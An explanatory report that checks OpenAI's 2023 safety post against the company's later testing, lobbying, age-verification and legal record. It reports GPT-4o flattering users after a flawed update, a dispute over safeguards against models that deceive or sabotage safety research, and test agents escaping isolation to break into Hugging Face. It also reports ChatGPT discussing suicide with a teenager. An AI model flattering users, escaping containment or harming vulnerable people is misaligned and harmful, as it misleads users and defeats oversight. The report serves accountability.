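# OpenAI's April 2023 post "Our approach to AI safety": what it committed to and how its conduct has been checked

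## What the post said, and why it appeared when it did

OpenAI published *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), a statement of about 1,200 words, on its website on 5 April 2023. It describes how the company tests its AI systems before release, watches how people use them afterwards, protects children, handles personal data and tries to make its systems' answers more accurate. Sam Altman (2023), who heads OpenAI, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that the company "studies, builds, and deploys artificial intelligence". Its best-known product is ChatGPT, a chatbot it released to the public in November 2022. ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. OpenAI's newest model at the time of the post was GPT-4, which it released on 14 March 2023 and used as the post's main example.

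### Three weeks in spring 2023

On 20 March, six days after GPT-4 came out, a leak briefly let some ChatGPT users see other users' chat and payment information, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023).

The Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with risks from powerful technologies, then published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The letter was dated 22 March, but the press took it up a week later, when Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatures. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and imposed by governments if the laboratories would not agree to it. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, with outside auditors,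 that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training future systems might become important "at some point", and said that point was "now".

On 30 March, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order telling OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four grounds: OpenAI had not informed people about its use of their data, it had no proper legal basis for training its algorithms on that data, ChatGPT's statements about people did not always match the facts, and OpenAI had no means of checking users' ages, although its terms set a minimum of 13. WilmerHale's *Italy's Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) notes that the Garante was also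 concerned about the March bug. The order restricted data processing, though news reports called it a ban. OpenAI itself then blocked Italian users.

On 4 April President Joe Biden called on AI developers to take responsibility for the safety of their products. OpenAI published its post "just hours after" his statement, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amid ‘hallucinations,’ OpenAI details how it’s striving to improve the accuracy* (2023). On the day of the post, Altman and several colleagues met the Garante by video call, the Italian outlet Decode39 reported.

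OpenAI's post does not mention the letter, Italy or the leak. The evidence that it was responding to them is its timing and how closely its headings match the complaints. It has sections on privacy and children, published days after an order about both, and one on accuracy, which the Garante had also raised as a concern. It twice mentions the six months OpenAI spent on GPT-4 before release, the same length as the pause the signatories wanted. This evidence is circumstantial, but the overlap is hard to attribute to chance. The six months do not address the letter's request, though, because the signatories wanted laboratories to stop *training* stronger models. OpenAI's six months fell between the end of GPT-4's training and its release, and a company can wait that long before every release while continuously training the next model.

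Italy's restriction lasted four weeks. In *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali set nine conditions, seven of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a notice, addressed to non-users as well as users of ChatGPT, explaining how it used personal data in training. It had to give people in Italy a way to object to that use, and a way to have false statements about themselves corrected or, where that was technically impossible, their data erased. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and it had to ask Italian users their age. The other two conditions, a plan for age verification and an information campaign in the Italian media, had separate deadlines.

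ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI said it had "addressed or clarified the issues" (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands*). The Garante continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI, but a Rome court annulled the fine in 2026 on jurisdictional grounds, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

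### The six parts of the post

OpenAI began with testing, under the heading "Building increasingly safe AI systems". It wrote that before "releasing any new system" it conducts "rigorous testing", asks outside experts for feedback, and builds safety and monitoring systems. It also works on the model's behaviour with methods such as reinforcement learning with human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers are used to train it further. For GPT-4, this work took "more than 6 months" after training ended. OpenAI ended the section by calling for regulation to make such practices widespread.

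In the second part, "Learning from real-world use to improve safeguards", OpenAI argues for what it calls iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and correcting them based on what real use reveals. It says no laboratory can foresee every abuse, so it releases new systems "cautiously and gradually" to "a steadily broadening group of people", with "substantial safeguards in place". It keeps its most capable models on its own servers and gives outside developers access through an API, an interface for connecting other software, so that it can watch for misuse and act on it. Another reason OpenAI gives for gradual release is that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI.

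The section "Protecting children" has the most detail. Users had to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, and OpenAI was "looking into verification options". It prohibited hateful, harassing, violent and adult content, and reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed material. OpenAI used Safer, a product from the organisation Thorn, to detect known child sexual abuse material that users tried to upload to its image tools and report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. It also described work with Khan Academy, an educational non-profit, on safeguards for a tutoring assistant.

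In "Respecting privacy", OpenAI acknowledged that its training data includes personal information from the public internet. It wrote that it does not use data "for selling our services, advertising, or building profiles of people". It also said it removes personal information from training data "where feasible", trains its models to refuse requests for private individuals' details, and will "respond to requests" for deletion. This wording does not commit OpenAI to deleting the information, since it could respond by refusing.

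The fifth part, "Improving factual accuracy", concerns hallucinations, the false statements that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI said it had used answers that ChatGPT users flagged as wrong to make GPT-4 "40% more likely to produce factual content" than GPT-3.5, but acknowledged that it had "much more work to do".

Under "Continued research and engagement", OpenAI said it would be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models and might sometimes need longer than the six months it had spent on GPT-4. It concluded from this that policymakers and AI companies must ensure effective governance worldwide, "so no one cuts corners to get ahead".

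### Four kinds of sentence

Anyone holding OpenAI to this post needs to distinguish between the different kinds of statements it makes, because different evidence counts against each.

Some of the post's statements report past work. Nothing OpenAI did later can change whether it "spent more than 6 months" on GPT-4, but records from the time could refute the claim. It would be false if GPT-4 finished training after the middle of September 2022, because its release was on 14 March 2023. The two percentages also report past measurements, which one could check by examining how OpenAI made them or by repeating them.

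Most of the post's statements describe a standing practice. OpenAI wrote, "Prior to releasing any new system we conduct rigorous testing." Because this covers "any" new system, releasing even one without testing would disprove it. But OpenAI did not define "rigorous", so a critic and the company could disagree about whether the same week of tests qualified. Some of the statements are almost impossible to refute, such as "looking into verification options", which would be true if a few employees had held a meeting about it.

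The post describes OpenAI's practices in the present tense, so its claims are about what the company was doing in April 2023. If OpenAI tested every new system thoroughly in 2023 and stopped in 2025, its statement that it did so was true when published, though it would be false if repeated after the change. The company might be at fault for leaving the post up, but it would not have lied in 2023. Showing that OpenAI misled people in April 2023 requires evidence about that time. Later evidence can show that a practice lapsed, which is a different charge but matters a good deal to anyone who relied on the practice.

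In the post, OpenAI promised, "We will be increasingly cautious with the creation and deployment of more capable models." The promise has no date or amount, so it can never be overdue, but it does imply a direction. Shorter testing periods for more capable models would be evidence against OpenAI having kept it. GPT-4's six months of testing provide a baseline, though OpenAI could fairly reply that better tools allow the same work to be done in less time.

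The post also states beliefs, such as "Regulation is needed". Events can't refute a statement about what a company thinks, but they could suggest it was insincere, for instance if OpenAI lobbied against the kind of rule it had publicly asked for. Even that evidence would be inconclusive, since a company can favour regulation and honestly oppose a particular bill.

A commitment here is a sentence in which OpenAI says what it does or will do, specifically enough to compare with its later conduct. Only the standing practices and the promises can meet this definition, and many of them are not specific enough.

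Journalists blurred these kinds of statement within a day. OpenAI stated a belief that powerful AI systems "should be subject to rigorous safety evaluations", but Cuthbertson (2023), in *OpenAI confronts AI dangers amid ChatGPT controversy*, reported the company as claiming that its systems *were* subject to them. He also described the six months as "safety testing", where OpenAI had written more broadly and vaguely of "working across the organization" to make GPT-4 safer and more aligned. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI, Makers Of ChatGPT, Commit To Developing Safe AI Systems* went further and credited OpenAI with "requiring age verification", when it had an age rule and was looking into ways to verify age. OpenAI is hardly responsible for these versions, so a fair check has to use its original wording.

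### First reactions

Many readers took the post as damage control. Mashable's *Amidst controversies, OpenAI insists safety is mission critical* (2023) called it a "whack-a-mole response" to bad news: the letter, Italy's ban, the leak, and a complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission. Apart from the assurance about exploring age verification, Mashable found mostly "boilerplate platitudes", with little on how OpenAI would reduce risks, enforce its policies or work with regulators. The criticism is fair, though a little harsh on the part about children, which names a tool and an organisation that receives the reports.

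*OPENAI PLAYS HOT POTATO IN SAFETY BLOG POST*, from the newsletter What Did OpenAI Do This Week, made a similar diagnosis, with the sharper complaint that the closing passage on global governance handed responsibility for the larger risks to people outside the company. It also pointed out that "looking into" verification is not the same as working on it, and that under-18s were plainly using ChatGPT already.

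Search Engine Journal reported that Twitter users complained the post ignored existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. One accused OpenAI of betraying its founding mission. They were right about the omission. The pause letter had raised loss of control of civilisation, but the words "existential" and "extinction" do not appear in OpenAI's post. The dangers it names are mostly those of a consumer product: abuse, unsuitable content, leaked personal details and false answers.

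The post also drew some approval. Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, told SiliconANGLE that it was good to see OpenAI being so proactive and hoped that Microsoft and Google would follow. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research welcomed what he called the company's "ethical principles" but doubted that self-governance would be enough to hold off government regulation.

### How OpenAI used the text again, and what standing it has

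In May 2023, Altman cited the post in his written testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee, presenting it to lawmakers as an account of how OpenAI works. That makes it harder to treat the post as only a quick response to two weeks of bad news, or its wording as something a press officer improvised.

OpenAI repeated parts of the post a year later, in a safety update published on 21 May 2024 for the AI summit in Seoul (OpenAI, 2024). The update lists ten practices that OpenAI said it was using and improving. Its paragraph on children opens almost as the 2023 one did, and it describes the arrangement with Thorn in nearly the same words. It also repeats the argument for offering models as services. It does not mention the age rule, the search for verification options, or the removal of personal information from training data, though leaving these out of a ten-point list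 does not withdraw them.

The update was more specific about testing than the post. OpenAI tied releases to its Preparedness Framework, the rules for rating severe risks that it had adopted in late 2023. It would not release a model that scored above "Medium" for risk until safeguards had lowered the score. Outsiders can at least compare a release with that rule. OpenAI also wrote that it would need to "introduce additional time for safety testing before major launches". This repeated the 2023 remark about taking longer than six months, again without saying how much longer.

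The original post remains a voluntary statement. It sets no deadlines, names no auditor, and does not commit OpenAI to reporting on its progress. Its two percentages describe results already achieved rather than targets. By contrast, the Garante's conditions, written six days later, all had dates, most specified something to build, and an authority was ready to check the result.

The eight commitments that OpenAI and six other companies made to the White House in July 2023 fall somewhere between the two. They were also voluntary, but the companies made them to a government, on subjects such as internal and external testing, protecting unreleased models from theft, and public reporting. They were narrower than the post in one respect, since at first they applied only to models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4, whereas the post referred to "any new system".

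Researchers have also checked the White House commitments systematically, which no one has done for the post. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to the 16 companies that had signed by 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed about three-quarters of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 (83.3%) against an average of 53%. It missed the indicators for detecting insider threats, reporting its model's limitations, reporting appropriate uses, empowering its trust and safety teams, and helping citizens understand the technology, an indicator no company met.

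That is a good result, but the score is a narrow measure of conduct. The researchers used only what companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024, and excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Companies got no credit for work they did not disclose, and they kept a point for a documented step even where their other behaviour contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with Thorn, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and blame the vague wording of the commitments and the lack of any mechanism to monitor them. They accepted blog posts as evidence, so a text like "Our approach to AI safety" could raise a company's score without anyone having checked whether it was true.

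## Checking the claims about testing and cautious release

OpenAI wrote that it rigorously tests "any new system" before release and asks outside experts for feedback. Outsiders rarely see those tests, so they can seldom judge their quality. They can sometimes find out how much time the testers had, and most public checking has focused on that.

### Six months, one week, a few days

The evidence supports the six-month figure for GPT-4. GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests and known risks, dates the end of training to August 2022, about seven months before release. OpenAI also reported there that it had engaged more than 50 outside experts to probe the model. These are the company's own statements, but it published them with the model, before the pause letter gave it a reason to stress how long it had taken.

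In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation of Altman in the New Yorker. They had interviewed more than a hundred people, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) in a lawsuit against OpenAI. Board members had found the internal safety reviews of GPT-4 incomplete, according to daily.dev's summary of the investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*. This bears directly on the post, which used GPT-4 as its example. But staff could have finished the reviews before launch, so the finding contradicts the post only if the gaps remained when GPT-4 was released in March 2023.

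OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model for text, speech and images, in May 2024. The Sun Journal called it OpenAI's "first big chance to apply the framework", referring to the Preparedness Framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post that the safety team had felt pressed to fit the framework's new tests for catastrophic risk into a single week. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*. OpenAI had sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

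In its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI wrote that red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had used snapshots of GPT-4o "for several months before deployment". Both this and the account of a rushed week can be true, because the red teamers were working on earlier versions and the week was for the catastrophic-risk tests. Some headlines therefore understated GPT-4o's testing when they described it as "one week of safety testing", but several months of red teaming would not make up for rushing a different set of tests.

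In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the company was giving staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its newest models. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, which summarised the newspaper's report. People involved said that tests were less thorough and resources too few, and attributed the hurry to competition with Meta, Google and xAI.

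This comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. The six months cover all of its safety work on GPT-4, which would include retraining the model and building monitoring systems as well as testing it, while the "days" are only the time that evaluators had with a model. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. Evaluators therefore had at least two months with GPT-4, so the fall to a few days is still steep.

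OpenAI replied that automated testing had made it more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This answer is reasonable for dangers testers already know about. Once someone has spent two months discovering that a model can do something harmful, colleagues can write an automated test for it and run it quickly on every later model. The answer is much weaker for abilities nobody has thought to test for, and a more capable model is likely to have some.

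Some of the complaints were about missing tests rather than testing time. OpenAI had committed to testing specially trained versions of its models to see how far someone could push them towards, for example, helping to develop biological weapons. Such testing requires custom data, further training (known as fine-tuning) and outside experts. The Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. In the safety report for o3-mini, a smaller model, OpenAI gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for any newer model, a gap that efficiency cannot explain. OpenAI answered that no standard requires fine-tuning and that it documents its methods openly. Both points are true, but they do not show how dangerous a fine-tuned o3-mini would be.

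A former technical employee also criticised OpenAI for testing "checkpoints", intermediate versions of a model that it then develops further. OpenAI said these were nearly identical to the final models. Outsiders can't verify that, and how much the practice matters depends on what OpenAI changes after testing.

None of this proves that OpenAI broke its promise on testing, since it set no minimum testing period in the post and did not define "rigorous". The evidence against its promise to be "increasingly cautious" with more capable models is stronger, because the reported testing times shrank from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI could rebut this by publishing, for each model, which tests it ran, on which version and for how long.

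It has sometimes published less than that. In April 2025, days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one at the leading edge of capability. OpenAI may still have tested the model, but without a report outsiders cannot tell whether it kept to the 2023 post, which covers "any new system", frontier or not. The following month the company opened a web page for its safety results and said it would publish results there more often. It described the page as showing "a subset" of its evaluations, according to *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often*.

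### Gradual release, and an update that went wrong

OpenAI also promised to release systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and to correct them as it learned. At the time of the post, it was doing this with GPT-4, which was available in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers.

A better test came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, by then ChatGPT's default model. Users soon complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published in May, OpenAI said the update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users, but some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It relied on the good results and launched the update anyway, and later called the launch the wrong decision.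 It also suspected that training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had made the problem worse, since people tend to like answers that agree with them.

In one way, iterative deployment worked as OpenAI said it would. The company tried the update on a small group, saw the fault once many people were using it, reversed the change, and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches. But the post's argument for learning from real use is that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". Here the warning came from the lab, and OpenAI overrode it because the trial users liked the product. Gradual release protects people only if the company measures the right thing while the group is small.

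### What OpenAI came to mean by caution

In March 2025 OpenAI restated its philosophy in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can, to arrive in a single jump. On that view, it made sense to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as practice for the jump. Its example was GPT-2, a 2019 language model that it had at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI now expected a continuous series of ever more useful systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe.

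Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and led policy research at OpenAI until late 2024, objected that this rewrote history. He wrote on X that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, and that security experts had thanked it for its caution. In his view, GPT-2 was an early example of iterative deployment, not a contrast to it. He was more worried that the new text seemed to set a burden of proof under which people treat concerns as alarmist, and a company keeps releasing models, until there is overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. With very advanced systems, he argued, that evidence may come too late.

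Brundage seems to be right about GPT-2, since it was released in stages, as the 2023 post recommends. His second point, about emphasis, is harder to settle. OpenAI did not withdraw its promise of growing caution, and a company can without contradiction think it was too cautious with weak models and take more care with strong ones. But the restatement gives OpenAI a ready explanation for moving faster, and it came a month before the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was doing so.

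In the post, OpenAI recommended dedicating "more time and resources" to safety research but didn't give an amount. In July 2023 it pledged a specific share of its computing power, or compute, when it set up Superalignment, a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI later described the pledge in a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit: "We plan to dedicate 20% of the compute we had secured by June 2023".

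OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never fulfilled the pledge and that its leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips it needed. According to daily.dev, the New Yorker investigation later put the team's actual share at 1–2%. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote as he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

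OpenAI closed the team after less than a year, though it could point out that it had "planned" to provide the computing power over four years, the time it had given itself to solve the problem. This pledge is separate from the 2023 post, and breaking it does not make anything in the post false. It is still the clearest case in OpenAI's record of a safety promise with a number attached, and the company fell far short of that number, by the accounts of the people who were supposed to benefit.

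### "So no one cuts corners to get ahead"

The post closes by calling for worldwide governance, on the familiar reasoning that a company loses customers if it takes longer over safety than its competitors, so all companies need the same rules.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework to prepare for the absence of such rules. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but only if it first confirms that the risks have really changed, publicly announces the adjustment, judges that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

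One argument for this clause is that a company's strict safeguards prevent little if a dangerous ability is already freely available elsewhere. But if every company adopted the same clause, the least careful developer would set the level of safeguards for the rest, who would each stay only slightly above it. This is the race that OpenAI had asked governments to prevent. OpenAI itself would also decide whether the clause's conditions were met, when it would have a commercial reason to decide that they were.

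OpenAI's lobbying also fits poorly with its call for regulation. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had pressed European officials to soften the EU's AI Act, the first broad law on AI. In a September 2022 paper, OpenAI had argued that a general-purpose system such as GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", the category with the heaviest duties, although people could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI told Time that officials had asked for its comments and that it supported the EU's aim of safe AI. The paper shows that OpenAI already held a narrow view of what the law should cover when it wrote "Regulation is needed" in April 2023.

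In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, follow them and submit to audits. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules on national security risks. Wiener replied that he too would prefer a federal law but did not expect Congress to pass one, and that OpenAI had not criticised any particular provision. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

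Kwon's position is compatible with the post, in which OpenAI calls for governance "at a global scale" and never mentions state law. But the bill would have required, in broad terms, the kind of practices that OpenAI said regulation should make universal. OpenAI preferred a law that did not exist to a bill that was close to passing. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was insincere, but it does make its call for regulation a weaker reason to trust the company.

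### From promises to law

In June 2025 two watchdog groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published *The OpenAI Files* (2025), a collection of documented concerns about the company. It draws on more than 200 sources and includes "multiple failures to live up to past safety commitments", according to the Tech Oversight Project's *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The summary page does not mention the 2023 post, and the older statements it compares with OpenAI's newer ones come from a 2019 announcement about the company's structure. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that much of the material had already appeared in the press, so the collection is more useful as an index than as new evidence. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

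Until California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, a watchdog could do little more than publish its findings. The law requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and forbids misleading statements about whether they have. Each company still chooses what to put in its framework.

Within weeks, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law, according to Nolan (2026), *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, which Altman had said was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework requires special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have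 put them in place.

OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when a model combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said it had concluded from tests and the judgment of internal experts that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked long-range autonomy, since the company admitted having no definitive test for it and an earlier, weaker model had already topped the benchmarks for autonomous work.

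The timing is the weakest part of OpenAI's defence. A law requiring a company to follow its own rules will not constrain it much if the company can decide what a rule means on the day it releases the model in question. The Attorney General's Office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI nine months later, but under other laws.

That suit followed an incident in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, even though it knew its safeguards were inadequate. He also alleges that the company missed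 signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped, and that it obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27.

These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes the picture they give. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that the company's spokesperson said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, the company pointed to the technical report it had published, an independent report it had commissioned, and stronger safeguards across its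 research systems.

*Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a reader's summary of California's complaint, lists three grounds under the state's Unfair Competition Law: misleading statements, unfair conduct in developing powerful models without matching safeguards, and creating a public nuisance. A court could reject the deception claim and still find against OpenAI on another ground. California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each of the two defendants.

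Bonta does not name the 2023 post in the complaint's introduction, and the assurances he describes there are mostly about other matters. In the post, OpenAI wrote about what it does before and after it releases a system to the public. It treated the laboratory as a safe place whose main drawback was how little one could learn there. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running on experimental models that OpenAI had not released, and Bonta says that the company puts safeguards in its public models and removes them for experiments. The attack could have happened even if OpenAI had kept every promise in the post about testing before release. The sentence most vulnerable to his case is a general one near the top of the post: "we work to ensure safety is built into our system at all levels".

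Statements this general can end up in court. In a June 2026 lawsuit mostly about harm to ChatGPT's users, Florida quotes OpenAI's 2025 restatement, including its line that safety is "core to our mission", as part of a marketing campaign. The 2023 post opens with nearly the same words, calling safety "critical to our mission". Under US consumer law, a practice is deceptive if it involves a material statement or omission likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. To win on a sentence like OpenAI's, a state would have to persuade a court that consumers take it as a factual claim about the product and rely on it, rather than seeing it as something every company says about itself.

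## Checking the claims about children and prohibited content

OpenAI's statements about children are easier to check than its general assurances about safety because they include an age rule, a list of banned content, a percentage and a reporting system. But OpenAI promised less in them than a quick reader might think. It required users to be at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's approval, but was only "looking into" ways to check their ages. Its ban on violent, adult and other content was a rule for users and did not guarantee that the models would refuse to produce it. It was still "working on features" for developers who wanted stricter limits on a model's answers.

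### Thirty-three months to an age check

OpenAI said in the post that it was looking into age verification. Within a week, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, set deadlines for it. The order of 11 April 2023 gave the company until 31 May to submit a plan and until 30 September to have a system running that would keep out children under 13, and teenagers without a parent's consent.

The order applied only in Italy. The wider effort became public in August and September 2025, around the time of the first lawsuit over a teenager's death. OpenAI announced parental controls in August and launched them the next month, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Ahead of Adult Content*. OpenAI explained in *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) that parents can set "quiet hours" when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts about possible self-harm. On 16 September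 Altman wrote that the company was "building an age-prediction system", as quoted in *OpenAI policy for teens* (2025).

OpenAI began rolling out that system on 20 January 2026, as it announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). This was 33 months after the post, and users in the EU waited some weeks longer.

OpenAI's age prediction model estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. It considers the age the user has stated, how long the account has existed, when and how the person uses it, and the general topics they discuss. If the model estimates that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous challenges and similar material. An adult misjudged as a minor can lift these restrictions by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. In Italy, Persona may ask for both, according to OpenAI's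 help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has also used the system to try to enrol all young users automatically in ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version of the chatbot, as Bonifacic reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* (2026). This version avoids romantic language and does not imply that it has feelings, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

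These measures all sort users by whether they are under 18. The 2023 rule also barred children under 13 and required parental approval for users aged 13 to 17, but OpenAI describes no step in age prediction that checks either requirement. Parents may link their account to a teenager's, but a teenager can use ChatGPT without that. OpenAI did not break its word by taking 33 months, because the post said only that it was looking into verification. But a parent who read the post in 2023 and expected a check soon would have been wrong.

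### How often the check fails

The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's age-prediction system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so at that rate the system would treat about 12 million as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since then. On its help page, OpenAI gives no error rate and says only that age prediction "is not perfect".

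The system also mistakes adults for teenagers. TechRadar reported in *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* that some adults were put in teen mode and objected to proving their age. If OpenAI treats people as minors on weaker evidence, it catches more teenagers but inconveniences more adults, so a published error rate would need to cover both mistakes. OpenAI says it chooses the safer experience when in doubt. That is the right default, but a 12% miss rate suggests the system often misclassified minors with high confidence. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the result because, as it explains in *Ads in ChatGPT*, it shows adverts on its free and cheapest plans only to accounts it takes to be adult.

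Correctly identifying a teenager helps only if the teen version works. In October 2026, the child safety group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after finding that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). The group's testers found that guardrails OpenAI had advertised were not working as promised (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*).

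In the 2023 post OpenAI also claimed to have "a robust system to monitor for abuse". The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a watchdog, tested the user-reporting part of such a system in September 2025. Its researchers used a 13-year-old's account to report 20 ChatGPT answers that they judged harmful, on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Two weeks later OpenAI had replied to one report, according to the group's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI could have acted on the others without replying, so the test is better evidence of how it treats people who report problems than of how well it monitors for abuse.

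### Raine v. OpenAI and the suits that followed

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT helped him draft a suicide note and discussed methods with him, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in the conversations, six times as often as he did (*ChatGPT may soon require ID verification from adults, CEO says*). Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants You to Prove You're Not a Child* reported that he shared evidence of self-harm and described plans to attempt suicide, but that the platform did not escalate any of it in a way that could have led someone to intervene.

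OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, it denied causing Raine's death. It said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he began using it, and that he had broken its terms of use. Those terms prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards and anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

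The last argument rests on the same age rule as the 2023 post. OpenAI had no age prediction in place while Raine was using ChatGPT, so the rule did little to protect him, but the company still used it as a defence. The court will decide whether that defence succeeds. It matters for judging the post because OpenAI relied in court on a requirement that it had told the public it did not yet know how to verify.

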